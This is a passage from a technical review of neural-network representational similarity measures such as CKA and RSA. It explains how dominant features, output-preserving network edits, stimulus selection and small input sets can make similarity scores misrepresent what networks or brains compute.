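Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by how well the corrected similarities matched human ratings of word similarity. Standardisation, which subtracts each unit's average and divides by its standard deviation, worked best and improved the match in almost every layer. Subtracting the average alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the oversized units also have very high variance. Ranking the units within each pattern helped in all layers, though often less than standardisation. The better match shows that the oversized units had obscured useful information about word meaning in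 the model, but not that the corrected distances reflect how much the model uses that information.

The problem persists in some newer models but not in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that activations reached around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. Models without such activations needed hundreds of components.

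Some researchers now remove the largest units before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five units with the highest variance. *LastOPD* (2026) compares the layers of a student language model with those of its teacher, once with all units and once without the top 1%. In the five models it examined, the largest unit was on average 32 to 83 times as active as the median one. Two models of the same lineage shared 93% of their top units, which could raise their CKA if these units also respond to the same inputs. Reporting both scores, as *LastOPD* does, at least shows how much CKA depends on a few units.

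Standardisation and removal work on single units, though, and a dominant feature can be spread across many. In network A, standardising the units gives colour and shape equal weight. If we rotate the network's activity by 45 degrees, each unit mixes colour and shape, and both units have the same variance. Standardising them then has no effect, and colour still explains 80% of the variance. The MLPs in section 3 resemble the rotated network, because most of their units respond to the easy feature. Standardisation is therefore a reasonable precaution against units with outsized variance, but we can't rely on it to correct the bias towards easy features.

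### Measures that compress large distances

The remaining options give less weight to differences among large distances. If an easy feature already places two inputs far apart, a difference in a hard feature has little further effect. The hard feature can then be detected among inputs that agree on the easy one.

CKA does this with the RBF kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

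The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance beyond which the kernel treats inputs as unrelated. The scores in the running example depend heavily on it:

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Share only the easy feature | Share only the hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At a bandwidth of 0.32, the kernel is 1 for identical patterns, 0.37 for patterns that differ only in the hard feature, and almost 0 for patterns that differ in the easy one. At a bandwidth of 0.1, any difference reduces the kernel to almost 0, so both features count equally.

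A very narrow kernel fails on real data, however, because noise makes every pattern slightly different. Each input then resembles only itself in both networks, so CKA approaches 1 regardless of what the networks compute. A very wide kernel loses its advantage over linear CKA. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) shows that the Gaussian score approaches the linear one as the bandwidth grows, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. This may partly explain why Kornblith and colleagues, who set the bandwidth as a fraction of the median distance, found little difference between the two kernels in most experiments.

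Topological RSA applies a similar idea to the RDM. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) describes a transform that maps distances below a lower threshold to 0, distances above an upper threshold to 1, and those in between linearly from 0 to 1. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, justifies this in terms of which inputs a noisy system could distinguish. Inputs that are far apart are already almost perfectly distinguishable, so moving them further apart adds little, while very close inputs are indistinguishable whatever their exact distance.

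The thresholds determine how much a hard feature counts. In the running example, the Euclidean distances are 0, 0.45, 1.41 and 1.48. With thresholds of 0 and 0.45, the transform gives a 1 to every pair that differs in either feature, and networks that share only one feature score 0.33, whichever feature it is. With thresholds of 0.5 and 1.4, pairs that differ only in the hard feature get a 0. This erases the hard feature, so two networks that share only the easy one score 1.

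Even with ideal thresholds, equal treatment of the features makes the scores difficult to read when there are many of them. If two networks each compute $m$ features and share $s$, and every difference counts as 1, the score is

$$\frac{2^s-1}{2^m-1}$$

Two networks that share four of their five features score only 0.48, and two that share one of five score 0.03. The scores are low because few pairs of inputs agree on nearly every feature, and only those pairs reveal an individual feature.

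Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted their MLPs' representations with t-SNE, a method that arranges points so that near neighbours stay together. The hard feature was easier to see than in plots of the first few principal components, but it was again hard to find when the network had four easy features.

Lin tested whether topological RSA could identify a brain region in one person from data on others, using fMRI recordings of eight regions in 24 people. He also tested whether it could match layers across ten copies of a convolutional network with different random initialisations. In the layer-matching test, versions that emphasised topology did about as well as those that emphasised ordinary distances. As in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, all the networks had learned the same task, so the result doesn't show whether compressing large distances helps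 detect a hard feature that one network computes and another lacks.

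## Can the score change while the computation stays the same, and the reverse?

The clearest way to separate a similarity score from computation is to change one and hold the other fixed. Researchers have altered representations without changing the network's outputs, which can shift the score to almost any value. They have also removed information from representations and found that the score may hardly change.

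### Pushing some of the patterns aside

If we shift some activation patterns parallel to a straight boundary between two classes, they stay on the same side and at the same distance from it, so a classifier that uses this boundary still works. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that such a shift can bring the CKA between the old and new patterns close to zero.

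In the terms of section 2, the push adds a feature: whether an input's pattern moved. If half of the patterns move by a distance $c$, this feature has variance $c^2/4$. In the network with an easy feature of variance 0.50 and a hard one of variance 0.05, pushing the patterns of a random half of the inputs by 2 along an unused direction lowers the CKA with the original to 0.45. A push of 4 lowers it to 0.12. The outputs stay exactly the same if the output weights ignore that direction.

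Davari and colleagues derived the limit for very large pushes. Let $\rho$ be the share of inputs that stay in place, $\bar{x}_S$ the average of their centered patterns, and $\lambda_i$ the variances of the principal components. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

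The fraction under the root is the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions that carry substantial variance. The middle factor is zero if the two groups of inputs had the same average pattern before the push, as with a random half. If the hard feature's value decides which patterns move, the limit in the example is 0.10. This matches the score in section 2 between a network with both features and one with only the hard feature, because the push has made the hard feature dominant.

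The theorem also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, one pattern of typical length and a participation ratio of 10, the limit is about 0.0003. But the outlier has to move about a hundred times the typical length of a pattern before its direction carries as much variance as all the other directions combined. If half of the patterns move, twice the typical length is enough.

Davari and colleagues generated artificial data by drawing 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. Nothing changed within either cube, yet CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2, both with a linear kernel and with two wider RBF kernels. The formula implies that the linear score levels off at about 0.11. The score with the narrowest RBF kernel did not change, but Davari and colleagues consider that kernel much less informative in general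 because it captures only very local relations.

The test was repeated on the last layer before the output of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Moving one class's activations in a direction that crossed no class boundaries lowered CKA between the original and altered activations to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of each set correctly.

### Drawing a picture with CKA scores

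Davari and colleagues made these pushes by hand, but they also changed the scores through training. Researchers often compute the CKA between every pair of layers in a network and display the results as a square map, from which they draw conclusions about depth or width. Davari and colleagues took a trained network and trained it further to bring its map close to a target map while keeping its outputs close to the original ones.

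The original network had a test accuracy of 85.9%. A version with very high CKA between all layers reached 85.5%, and one with CKA as low as possible between all layers reached 85.4%. Other versions, whose maps of CKA between layers resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. When networks of a larger design, ResNet-34, at up to five times the usual width were made to reproduce the map of one of ordinary width, their accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

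Equal accuracy doesn't prove equal outputs, since two networks can make different mistakes. But the training objective penalised differences in output, so the functions are probably close. When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a network with raised scores, they saw that part of one class had moved far from the rest of the data. The optimisation had produced the same kind of change that the theorem uses, although the objective didn't specify it.

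This weakens an inference from section 1, where high CKA between the later layers of a very deep network suggested that those layers added nothing. A separate classifier test supported that conclusion, which the CKA map alone could not have done.

### Linear networks with the same function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much the hidden representation can vary in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, where the hidden layer is $h = W_1x$ and the output is $W_2h$. As noted in section 1, an invertible linear change to the hidden layer leaves the output the same if the next weights undo it.

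Suppose the inputs are colour and shape, each +1 or −1 and independent, and the network has to output both. These three networks do so perfectly:

| Network | Hidden size of colour, shape | Output weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| E | 10, 1 | 0.1, 1 | 102 |
| F | 1, 10 | 1, 0.1 | 102 |

D, E and F all compute the same function, but the CKA is 0.71 between D and E and only 0.02 between E and F. It is just as easy to change the computation while keeping the score the same. Two copies of D have identical hidden layers, and therefore a CKA of 1, even if one outputs only colour and the other outputs only shape.

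Braun and colleagues sorted all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error into four groups, based on what else they minimise. "Size" here means the sum of squared entries.

| Solutions | What they minimise besides training error | Does the task determine the distances between hidden patterns? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map $W_2W_1$ | No |
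| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activity and of $W_2$ | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of $W_1$ and of $W_2$ | Yes |

Solutions in all four groups give the same outputs on the training inputs. The least-squares solutions, which include those with minimum weight norm, also agree on every other input. General solutions may differ on new inputs that vary in directions absent from the training data.

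The first two groups allow almost any arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues showed this with a task where a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden patterns, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. In the last two groups, the hidden layer can only be rotated or reflected, which doesn't change RSA or CKA scores. Braun and colleagues call the representations in these two groups task-specific.

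To test how this affects RSA, they let networks drift at random through the solutions in each group. The RSA score fluctuated unpredictably for least-squares solutions, whether or not the networks being compared computed the same function, but stayed constant for minimum-norm solutions. However, the two minimum-norm groups generally have different arrangements, so networks from different groups don't fully match even if they compute the same function.

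Linear regression from one network's activity to another's was no better. Its fit depended mainly on which groups the two networks came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

The same drift may occur in brains. Neuroscientists have observed in several species that the activity a stimulus evokes changes over time while behaviour stays stable. In the simulations, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed even though the network's output had not changed. Braun and colleagues therefore caution against interpreting such drift as a change in function.

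### Why noise in the weights matters

Trained systems so often have representations that reflect the task, which is odd if almost any representation would work. Braun and colleagues looked for a practical advantage that would favour the minimum-norm solutions.

Performance on new data depends on the combined map $W_2W_1$, so it does not favour one hidden layer over another that gives the same map. Robustness to noisy inputs does not either. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each input adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ to the expected error, and this amount is the same for networks D, E and F because they have the same combined map.

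Noise in the weights themselves is different. An error in the output weights does more damage if the hidden activity is large, and an error in the hidden layer does more damage if the output weights are large. Let $X$ now hold the $P$ training inputs as columns. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\right) + \text{constant}$$

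The solutions that minimise this are exactly those with minimum representation norm. In the example, if we add the same small amount of noise to every weight, the expected error is about 25 times larger in network E than in network D. Arbitrary representations are therefore a disadvantage in a system whose connections fluctuate, and also in a network trained with a penalty on large weights.

A task-specific representation can still have a dominant feature. In a minimum-weight-norm network, the hidden variance of a direction depends on how strongly it drives the output. If the task required colour outputs of ±10 and shape outputs of ±1, colour would have ten times the variance of shape. More importantly, the theorem rules out arbitrary imbalances between easy features but doesn't cover the imbalance between easy and hard ones, because linear networks can't compute hard features such as parity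 or "exclusive or".

Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set. They also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding units that don't feed into the output. When they added noise to the weights, most of these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Among those that did, networks with duplicated units lost accuracy most slowly, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

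### Making another network's features dominate

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They showed that a broad class of output-preserving changes comes down to three operations on the hidden units, and their inverses:

- **Adding** a unit whose output weight is zero, or a group of units whose effects on the output cancel.
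- **Duplicating** a unit and dividing its output weight among the copies.
- **Scaling** a unit's activity and dividing its output weight by the same factor. This works for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

To see the effect on a similarity score, write the Gram matrix as a sum with one term per distinct pattern of unit activity:

$$K = \sum_{\ell} \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top + \sum_k \gamma'_k\, u_k u_k^\top$$

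Each $f_\ell$ lists the responses across inputs of one unit required to compute the function, and each $u_k$ lists those of an auxiliary unit that could be removed. The expression has the same structure as the Gram matrix in section 2, except that its terms are single-unit responses instead of task features. Duplicating a unit or scaling up its responses raises its weight, so anyone who can edit the network can make any of these responses dominant.

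Suppose two networks each compute an easy feature with variance 0.50 and a hard feature with variance 0.05, and have neither feature in common. Their CKA is 0. The first network then gains ten identical units that respond to the second network's easy feature, each with variance 0.50 and an output weight of zero. The first network's outputs stay the same for every input, but its CKA with the second network rises to 0.99, and its CKA with its own earlier version is only 0.10.

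The edited network does represent the second network's easy feature, since a classifier could decode it. The score therefore describes the representation accurately, but it is wrong as evidence about what the network does with its inputs.

Theiss and colleagues studied how much such edits can change a score. Their score is the Pearson correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the network's Gram matrix and those of a fixed reference similarity matrix, which could come from a brain recording. The range of possible scores widens as the network gets more hidden units, up to a limit. For ReLU networks and closely related ones, this limit depends on the test inputs, the reference and the type of unit, but not on the function the network computes. Networks that compute entirely different functions can therefore approach the same highest and lowest scores.

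If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of values in each input, as is usual for images, then apart from special cases, networks computing any given function can have correlations arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1 with any reference. For $P$ inputs, $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ hidden units beyond the minimum are enough, which is 4,949 for 100 images and nearly half a million for 1,000. If the reference is another network with the same type of unit, the upper limit is always 1, because one can copy its units into the network and amplify them.

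As in the linear case, under certain conditions, all networks that compute the same function with the smallest possible weight norm have the same Gram matrix, whatever their width. Minimizing the norm removes the auxiliary units and weights each remaining response according to its contribution to the output.

Minimum-norm selection picks one representation per function, but different functions can solve the same task. Theiss and colleagues trained many small ReLU networks on "exclusive or" and found six main solutions with two hidden units, which fall into two families. Networks from different families give the right answer for all four training inputs but compute different functions between those inputs, and their Gram matrices are nearly uncorrelated. Ordinary gradient descent produced both families. Minimum-norm selection fixes the representation within each of the six solutions, but it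 gives no reason to expect similar representations across the two families.

The analysis does not cover deeper networks, which can change in more ways while still computing the same function. Theiss and colleagues also do not claim to have listed every change that preserves a function, so the true range of scores could be wider than they calculate.

### Deleting most of a representation

In the opposite failure, the score stays high while information disappears. Ding and colleagues tested for this in the language model BERT by deleting the principal components of a layer's activity one by one, starting with the smallest. At each step, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining activity to tell whether a film review was positive or negative.

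To decide when a measure had noticed the loss, they needed a benchmark for what counts as a large difference. They used the average difference between BERT models that had been trained from different random starting weights. These are the results for the last layer, where the classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion and guessing would give 50%:

| Measure | Components deleted before it registers | Classifier accuracy at that point |
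|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the squared difference that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

The variance weighting explains why CKA reacts so late. If we keep only some of the components, the CKA between the full and the reduced representation is

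$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

The Procrustes distance depends on the same expression without the squares, so small components affect it more. Deleting the hard feature from the 0.50/0.05 example gives a CKA of 0.995 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.953.

CCA's early reaction has a drawback. Ding and colleagues also compared layers between BERT models that differed only in their starting weights. Projection-weighted CCA rated the seventh layers of two such models as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did not have this problem. A measure can therefore detect small losses simply because it responds to nearly any difference.

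Ding and colleagues turned both tests into a general procedure. They collected representations that varied in some respect, such as depth or starting weights, and picked one as a reference. They then checked whether representations further from the reference under a given measure also differed more from it in a functional score, such as classifier accuracy. The Procrustes distance did consistently well across these benchmarks, but on one set, which involved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

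The deletion test shows what a new classifier can read from the activity, but BERT itself may not have used that information. Ding and colleagues did not feed the reduced activity back into the model to see whether its predictions got worse. The test therefore shows that CKA can miss a large loss of decodable information, but not that it can miss a change in computation.

Cloos and colleagues reached a similar result from the other direction. Their optimised data, described in section 2, could score close to 1 without encoding a task variable as well as the brain recordings did.

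The formula above also gives the score needed to rule out such a gap. A representation with no trace of one component of the reference cannot score above the value for deleting that component. In the 0.50/0.05 example, only a CKA above 0.995 guarantees that the hard feature is present. This threshold depends on how variance is distributed in the reference, so no single threshold works for every dataset.

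Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on the same images with random labels, and an untrained one. CKA was high between their early layers, but the filters in those layers looked very different, and linear classifiers showed that the layers were not equally useful for recognising objects. One likely reason for the high scores is that early layers pass on much of the variation in the images, and all three networks receive the same images.

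### Reorganising the units

RSA and CKA also don't measure how a network divides work among its units, because a rotation can turn specialised units into mixed ones without changing the Gram matrix. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested whether this matters in trained networks.

They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a term to the training objective that made units preferring the same digit respond more similarly, so the units formed clusters specialised for particular digits. To measure the change, they treated each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to the inputs. They then compared the shapes of the resulting clouds using an index based on the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances between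 points in one cloud can be matched to those in another.

| Measure, relative to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The values are averages over 20 networks of each kind, and both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. In Marr's levels of analysis, a difference in how the work is divided among units is a difference in implementation and perhaps in mechanism, so RSA and CKA need not detect it if the question is what the networks compute.

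However, the networks also behaved slightly differently. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the clustered ones 28.2%. This difference is statistically significant, but neither RSA nor CKA reflected it.

Bertram and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in recordings from mice. They compared whole populations of neurons with small samples, either spread across all response types or concentrated in a few. RSA and CKA scores between the sample and the full population stayed near their maximum for both kinds of sample in nearly all datasets. But in recordings from the visual cortex of mice shown striped patterns, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each response by the responses most similar to it, had an accuracy of 0.80 for the spread-out sample and 0.20 for the concentrated one.

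### Computing on encrypted data

In all these examples, a researcher who knew which feature to look for could still find it in the activity. Lampinen and colleagues describe a limiting case, homomorphic encryption, in which even this researcher could not find the feature. Homomorphic encryption methods compute on encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to what the same step would have produced on the original data.

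Addition gives a simple example. Suppose one person wants another to add 3 and 4 without seeing either number. The first person picks two random keys, say 58 and 91, and adds 58 to 3 and 91 to 4, which gives 61 and 95. The second person sees only these two results and adds them, keeping the last two digits of the sum, to get 56. The keys add up to 49 under the same rule, and the first person subtracts 49 from 56 to get 7, the correct answer.

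Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications on encrypted data. If each input gets fresh random keys, two encryptions of the same number look unrelated, so distances between encrypted patterns reveal nothing useful about the inputs. Such a system could compute the same features as an ordinary network and still have an RSA score near zero with it. The example shows that computation does not require a representation to resemble what it is used for, though Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that brains or trained networks encrypt their activity.

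### Are these the solutions that training finds?

Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may help explain why real systems have simpler representations. Efficiency, the demands of behaviour and the way networks learn may exclude most solutions that are possible in principle. If so, the constructions in this section are weak evidence about two networks trained in the usual way.

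Braun and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their digit network learned a task-specific representation when trained from small starting weights, and the elephants appeared only after the researchers optimised for them. They also cite evidence that gradient descent tends to favour certain solutions even without an explicit penalty on large weights. Davari and colleagues likewise accept that some of their changes may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

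But ordinary training still leaves some room for the score and the computation to vary separately. It produced both families of "exclusive or" networks, and the misleading scores between networks trained on easy and hard features in section 4 also arose without manipulation. Lampinen and colleagues note that all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer in their two-output network must be irrelevant to behaviour, because the two outputs depend on only two directions in that layer. Davari and colleagues cite a natural case of the outlier effect from earlier work, in which a few unusual images caused the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks.

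Some researchers expect harder tasks to narrow the range of possible solutions, since fewer solutions can meet stricter demands. Theiss and colleagues reply that this need not happen if networks grow along with their tasks, because each additional unit restores some of the freedom. Their proofs don't settle whether training uses that freedom, which is an empirical question.

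## How do the chosen stimuli affect comparisons between models and brains?

A researcher can change the similarity score between two systems without changing either system, by showing them different inputs. How much each feature varies depends on the set of inputs, so the choice of inputs helps determine which feature dominates.

Take the running example, in which the easy feature has variance 0.50 and the hard one 0.05. These values assume that half of the inputs have each feature. If only a share $p$ of the inputs has the easy feature, its variance falls to $4p(1-p) \times 0.50$. With the hard feature unchanged, the CKA scores become:

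| Inputs with the easy feature | Variance of the easy feature | Share only the easy feature | Share only the hard feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 2.6% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the inputs reveal the hard feature perfectly and hide the easy one. Networks that share the easy feature therefore appear to have nothing in common, so this set of inputs is no more neutral than the first.

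### Features that vary together

The inputs also determine how strongly features correlate. By the formula for correlated features in section 2, two systems that each represent a single, different feature have a CKA of $\rho^2$. If shape and texture correlate at 0.9 across a set of images, a system that represents only shape and one that represents only texture score 0.81, but the same two systems score 0 on a set where shape and texture are uncorrelated.

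Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) named two problems with RSA in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. In the "mimic effect", confounded stimuli give dissimilar systems a high RSA score. In the "modulation effect", the score between two systems depends on the stimuli used to test them.

The first demonstration used two fixed mathematical functions in place of networks. One compares points by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between them. In one set of points, those closer together also tended to have smaller angles between them, and the two similarity matrices were highly correlated. The same two functions produced weakly correlated matrices for another set of points.

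Next, they trained a convolutional network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained three more copies on altered photographs, in which the position of a single pixel indicated the class. The distances between the ten pixel positions correlated positively with the distances between the ten classes in the ordinary network for one copy, were uncorrelated with them for another, and correlated negatively for the third.

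The ordinary network ignored the pixel. The three pixel networks classified the altered photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on unaltered ones. When Dujmović and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers on unaltered photographs, all three pixel networks had low RSA scores with the ordinary network. On altered photographs, the pixel network with matching positions scored about as high as two ordinary networks do with each other, while the other two scored much lower. All three pixel networks relied on the same kind of cue and gave the same correct answers, so the difference in scores must come from where the pixels were.

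The method also worked with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the RSA score of a network trained on ordinary photographs, provided that the patch positions were chosen to match the macaque RDM.

To address the objection that real confounds are not arranged to match a brain, Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment with a widely used set of images in six categories, and placed the confounding pixels using only the category hierarchy. For example, pixels for animate things were near one another and far from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were nearer to one another than to those for bodies. A network trained on these images correlated with human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. When the pixels were placed at random, the correlation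 was significantly lower.

This is more worrying because many visual properties probably follow such a hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in colour, texture and shape. A follow-up workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), calls these cases "second-order confounds" and argues that current datasets probably contain them. The experiments show that such a confound is enough to produce a high score, but not that it explains the scores of ordinary networks. Testing that would require images in which the properties vary independently.

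Dujmović and colleagues conclude that RSA is a poor basis for choosing a model but can help to reject one, because any model with the correct mechanism must reproduce the brain's similarity structure. That argument holds for a model's mechanism, but a low RSA score can't rule out that the model computes the same features as the brain, as the two methods for "exclusive or" showed.

They also discuss a philosophical reply, the "holistic" view that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, two systems with the same distances between their representations have similar representations by definition, so there is no error to explain. The view is consistent, but a researcher who holds it gives up on using the score to find out whether a system recognises objects by their shape, their texture or a pixel.

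### Similarity inherited from the images

Two networks can also look alike because both preserve similarities that already exist between the images. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui and colleagues made two random networks by adding noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a copy with further training on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have much more in common.

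Their correction estimates how much of each network's Gram matrix follows from the input and subtracts it. If $K_0$ is the Gram matrix of the raw images, the corrected matrix is

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the entry-by-entry products. This is an ordinary regression of one list of similarities on another. For CKA, they also remove any negative eigenvalues from the result, so that it is again a valid kernel matrix. For RSA, they do the same regression with distances. After the correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the related ones 0.72.

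In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs in which one network had learned ImageNet and the other CIFAR-10. On average across the network's blocks, CKA scored 24% of the trained pairs as clearly more similar than the random ones, and the correction raised this to 50%. For RSA, the share rose from 2% to 25%. In the deeper half of the network, no version of either measure distinguished the trained pairs from the random ones. They suspect the networks really do differ there, because the datasets contain different classes.

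The correction addresses a different problem from dominance. Suppose the input consists of ten independent bits with equal variance, and the easy feature is one of them. The regression subtracts equally from all ten bits, so it removes only a tenth of the easy feature's variance. Networks that share only the easy feature then score 0.988 instead of 0.990, and networks that share only the hard feature score 0.012 instead of 0.010. If the easy feature is the only thing that varies in the input, the regression removes it completely, even when both networks compute and use it.

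### A few images that decide the score

Sometimes a small part of the stimulus set determines the result. In very deep or wide networks, CKA often shows a large block of consecutive layers that look nearly the same. These layers share a dominant first principal component, but that component is very different in two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to individual images.

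Most images had small values on the component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These few images had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced whole images with a single colour, plain blue produced even larger activity in the first network, as did plain white in the second.

They then excluded the most extreme 10% of the images from the comparison. The block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. Blocks also appeared with RBF and cosine kernels, though less strongly than with the linear kernel, and disappeared in the same way.

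Background colour is a dominant feature in these networks. Nguyen and colleagues prevented the block from forming by penalising the dominant component during training, and the networks generalised just as well. The few images that produce the most activity make different layers of one network look alike, but they make two networks with the same training look different because one responds to blue and the other to white. A researcher can easily check for this by recomputing the score without those images.

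### Broad categories and narrow ones

Most vision stimulus sets contain many kinds of object. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) argues that CKA computed on such a set mostly measures whether two networks separate the same categories, and reveals little about whether they agree on individual images. Its entries won both tracks of the 2026 Re-Align Challenge, a competition on comparing representations. In one track, competitors had to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would agree as little as possible.

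The write-up of the winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, gives the reasoning. Split a network's activity into $X = M + W$, where each row of $M$ is the average pattern for that image's category and $W$ holds the deviations from it. The centered Gram matrix is then

$$K_c = H\left(MM^\top + MW^\top + WM^\top + WW^\top\right)H$$

When the stimuli come from well-separated categories, the differences between category means are much larger than the differences within categories. Competent classifiers agree on the category structure, so the CKA between them is high. If all the images come from one category, centering removes their shared mean, and only the differences within the category remain.

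The competitors used photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven wild relatives. They searched 6,250 candidates for the 1,000 images that together gave the lowest average CKA across 25 models. The average CKA on the full set of models was 0.446.

The dog breeds in *Dogs aren't Cars* are themselves ImageNet classes that many of these models learned to tell apart, so its description of the dog images as free of any categorical signal goes too far. The low score reflects the search as well as the restriction to dogs. The write-up gives no result for randomly selected dog photographs, so we don't know how much of the disagreement would appear in an ordinary experiment that used only dogs.

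*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measured the effect of the stimulus set in a case where the right answer is known. Phoneticians can place every vowel in a plane by its two lowest resonances, which roughly track the height and position of the tongue. The distances between vowels in this plane do not depend on any neural network. The study used RSA to test how well 27 representations of speech reproduced these distances in 15 languages. Trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, simple unlearned spectral measurements scored 0.85, and untrained networks scored 0.50.

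Khaous and Wisniewski tested the claim that trained models do better than the spectral measurements. For English, which has 28 vowel categories in their data, they drew hundreds of random subsets of the categories and computed the gap between the models and the measurements for each. The gaps from two random subsets of five categories differ by 0.146 on average, while the gap itself is only 0.0545. Excluding implausible subsets reduced the variation by about a fifth. The average gap changed by only 0.005 between five and 28 categories.

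The number of vowel categories also affects the scores. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, which made the weak ones look better than they were.

The ranking of the 27 representations was more stable than the gaps. Rankings from two random sets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for sets of five. Switching between RSA, CKA and a Procrustes measure changed the gap much less than switching vowels did. Khaous and Wisniewski did not measure how much variance each feature explained, so they showed how much the choice of stimuli matters but not whether dominant features are the reason. Their result also concerns category averages, which are common in neuroscience, while machine-learning studies often compare individual inputs.

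### Too few inputs

Small stimulus sets cause a separate problem, which is easy to confuse with dominance. Ordinary CKA is inflated when there are fewer inputs than units. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with $N$ inputs and $P$ units each, an approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) cite in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives

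$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

With 720 images, the CKA score rises from 0.12 for 100 units to 0.93 for 10,000. The inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each input's similarity to itself is large in both systems. Debiased CKA removes this contribution.

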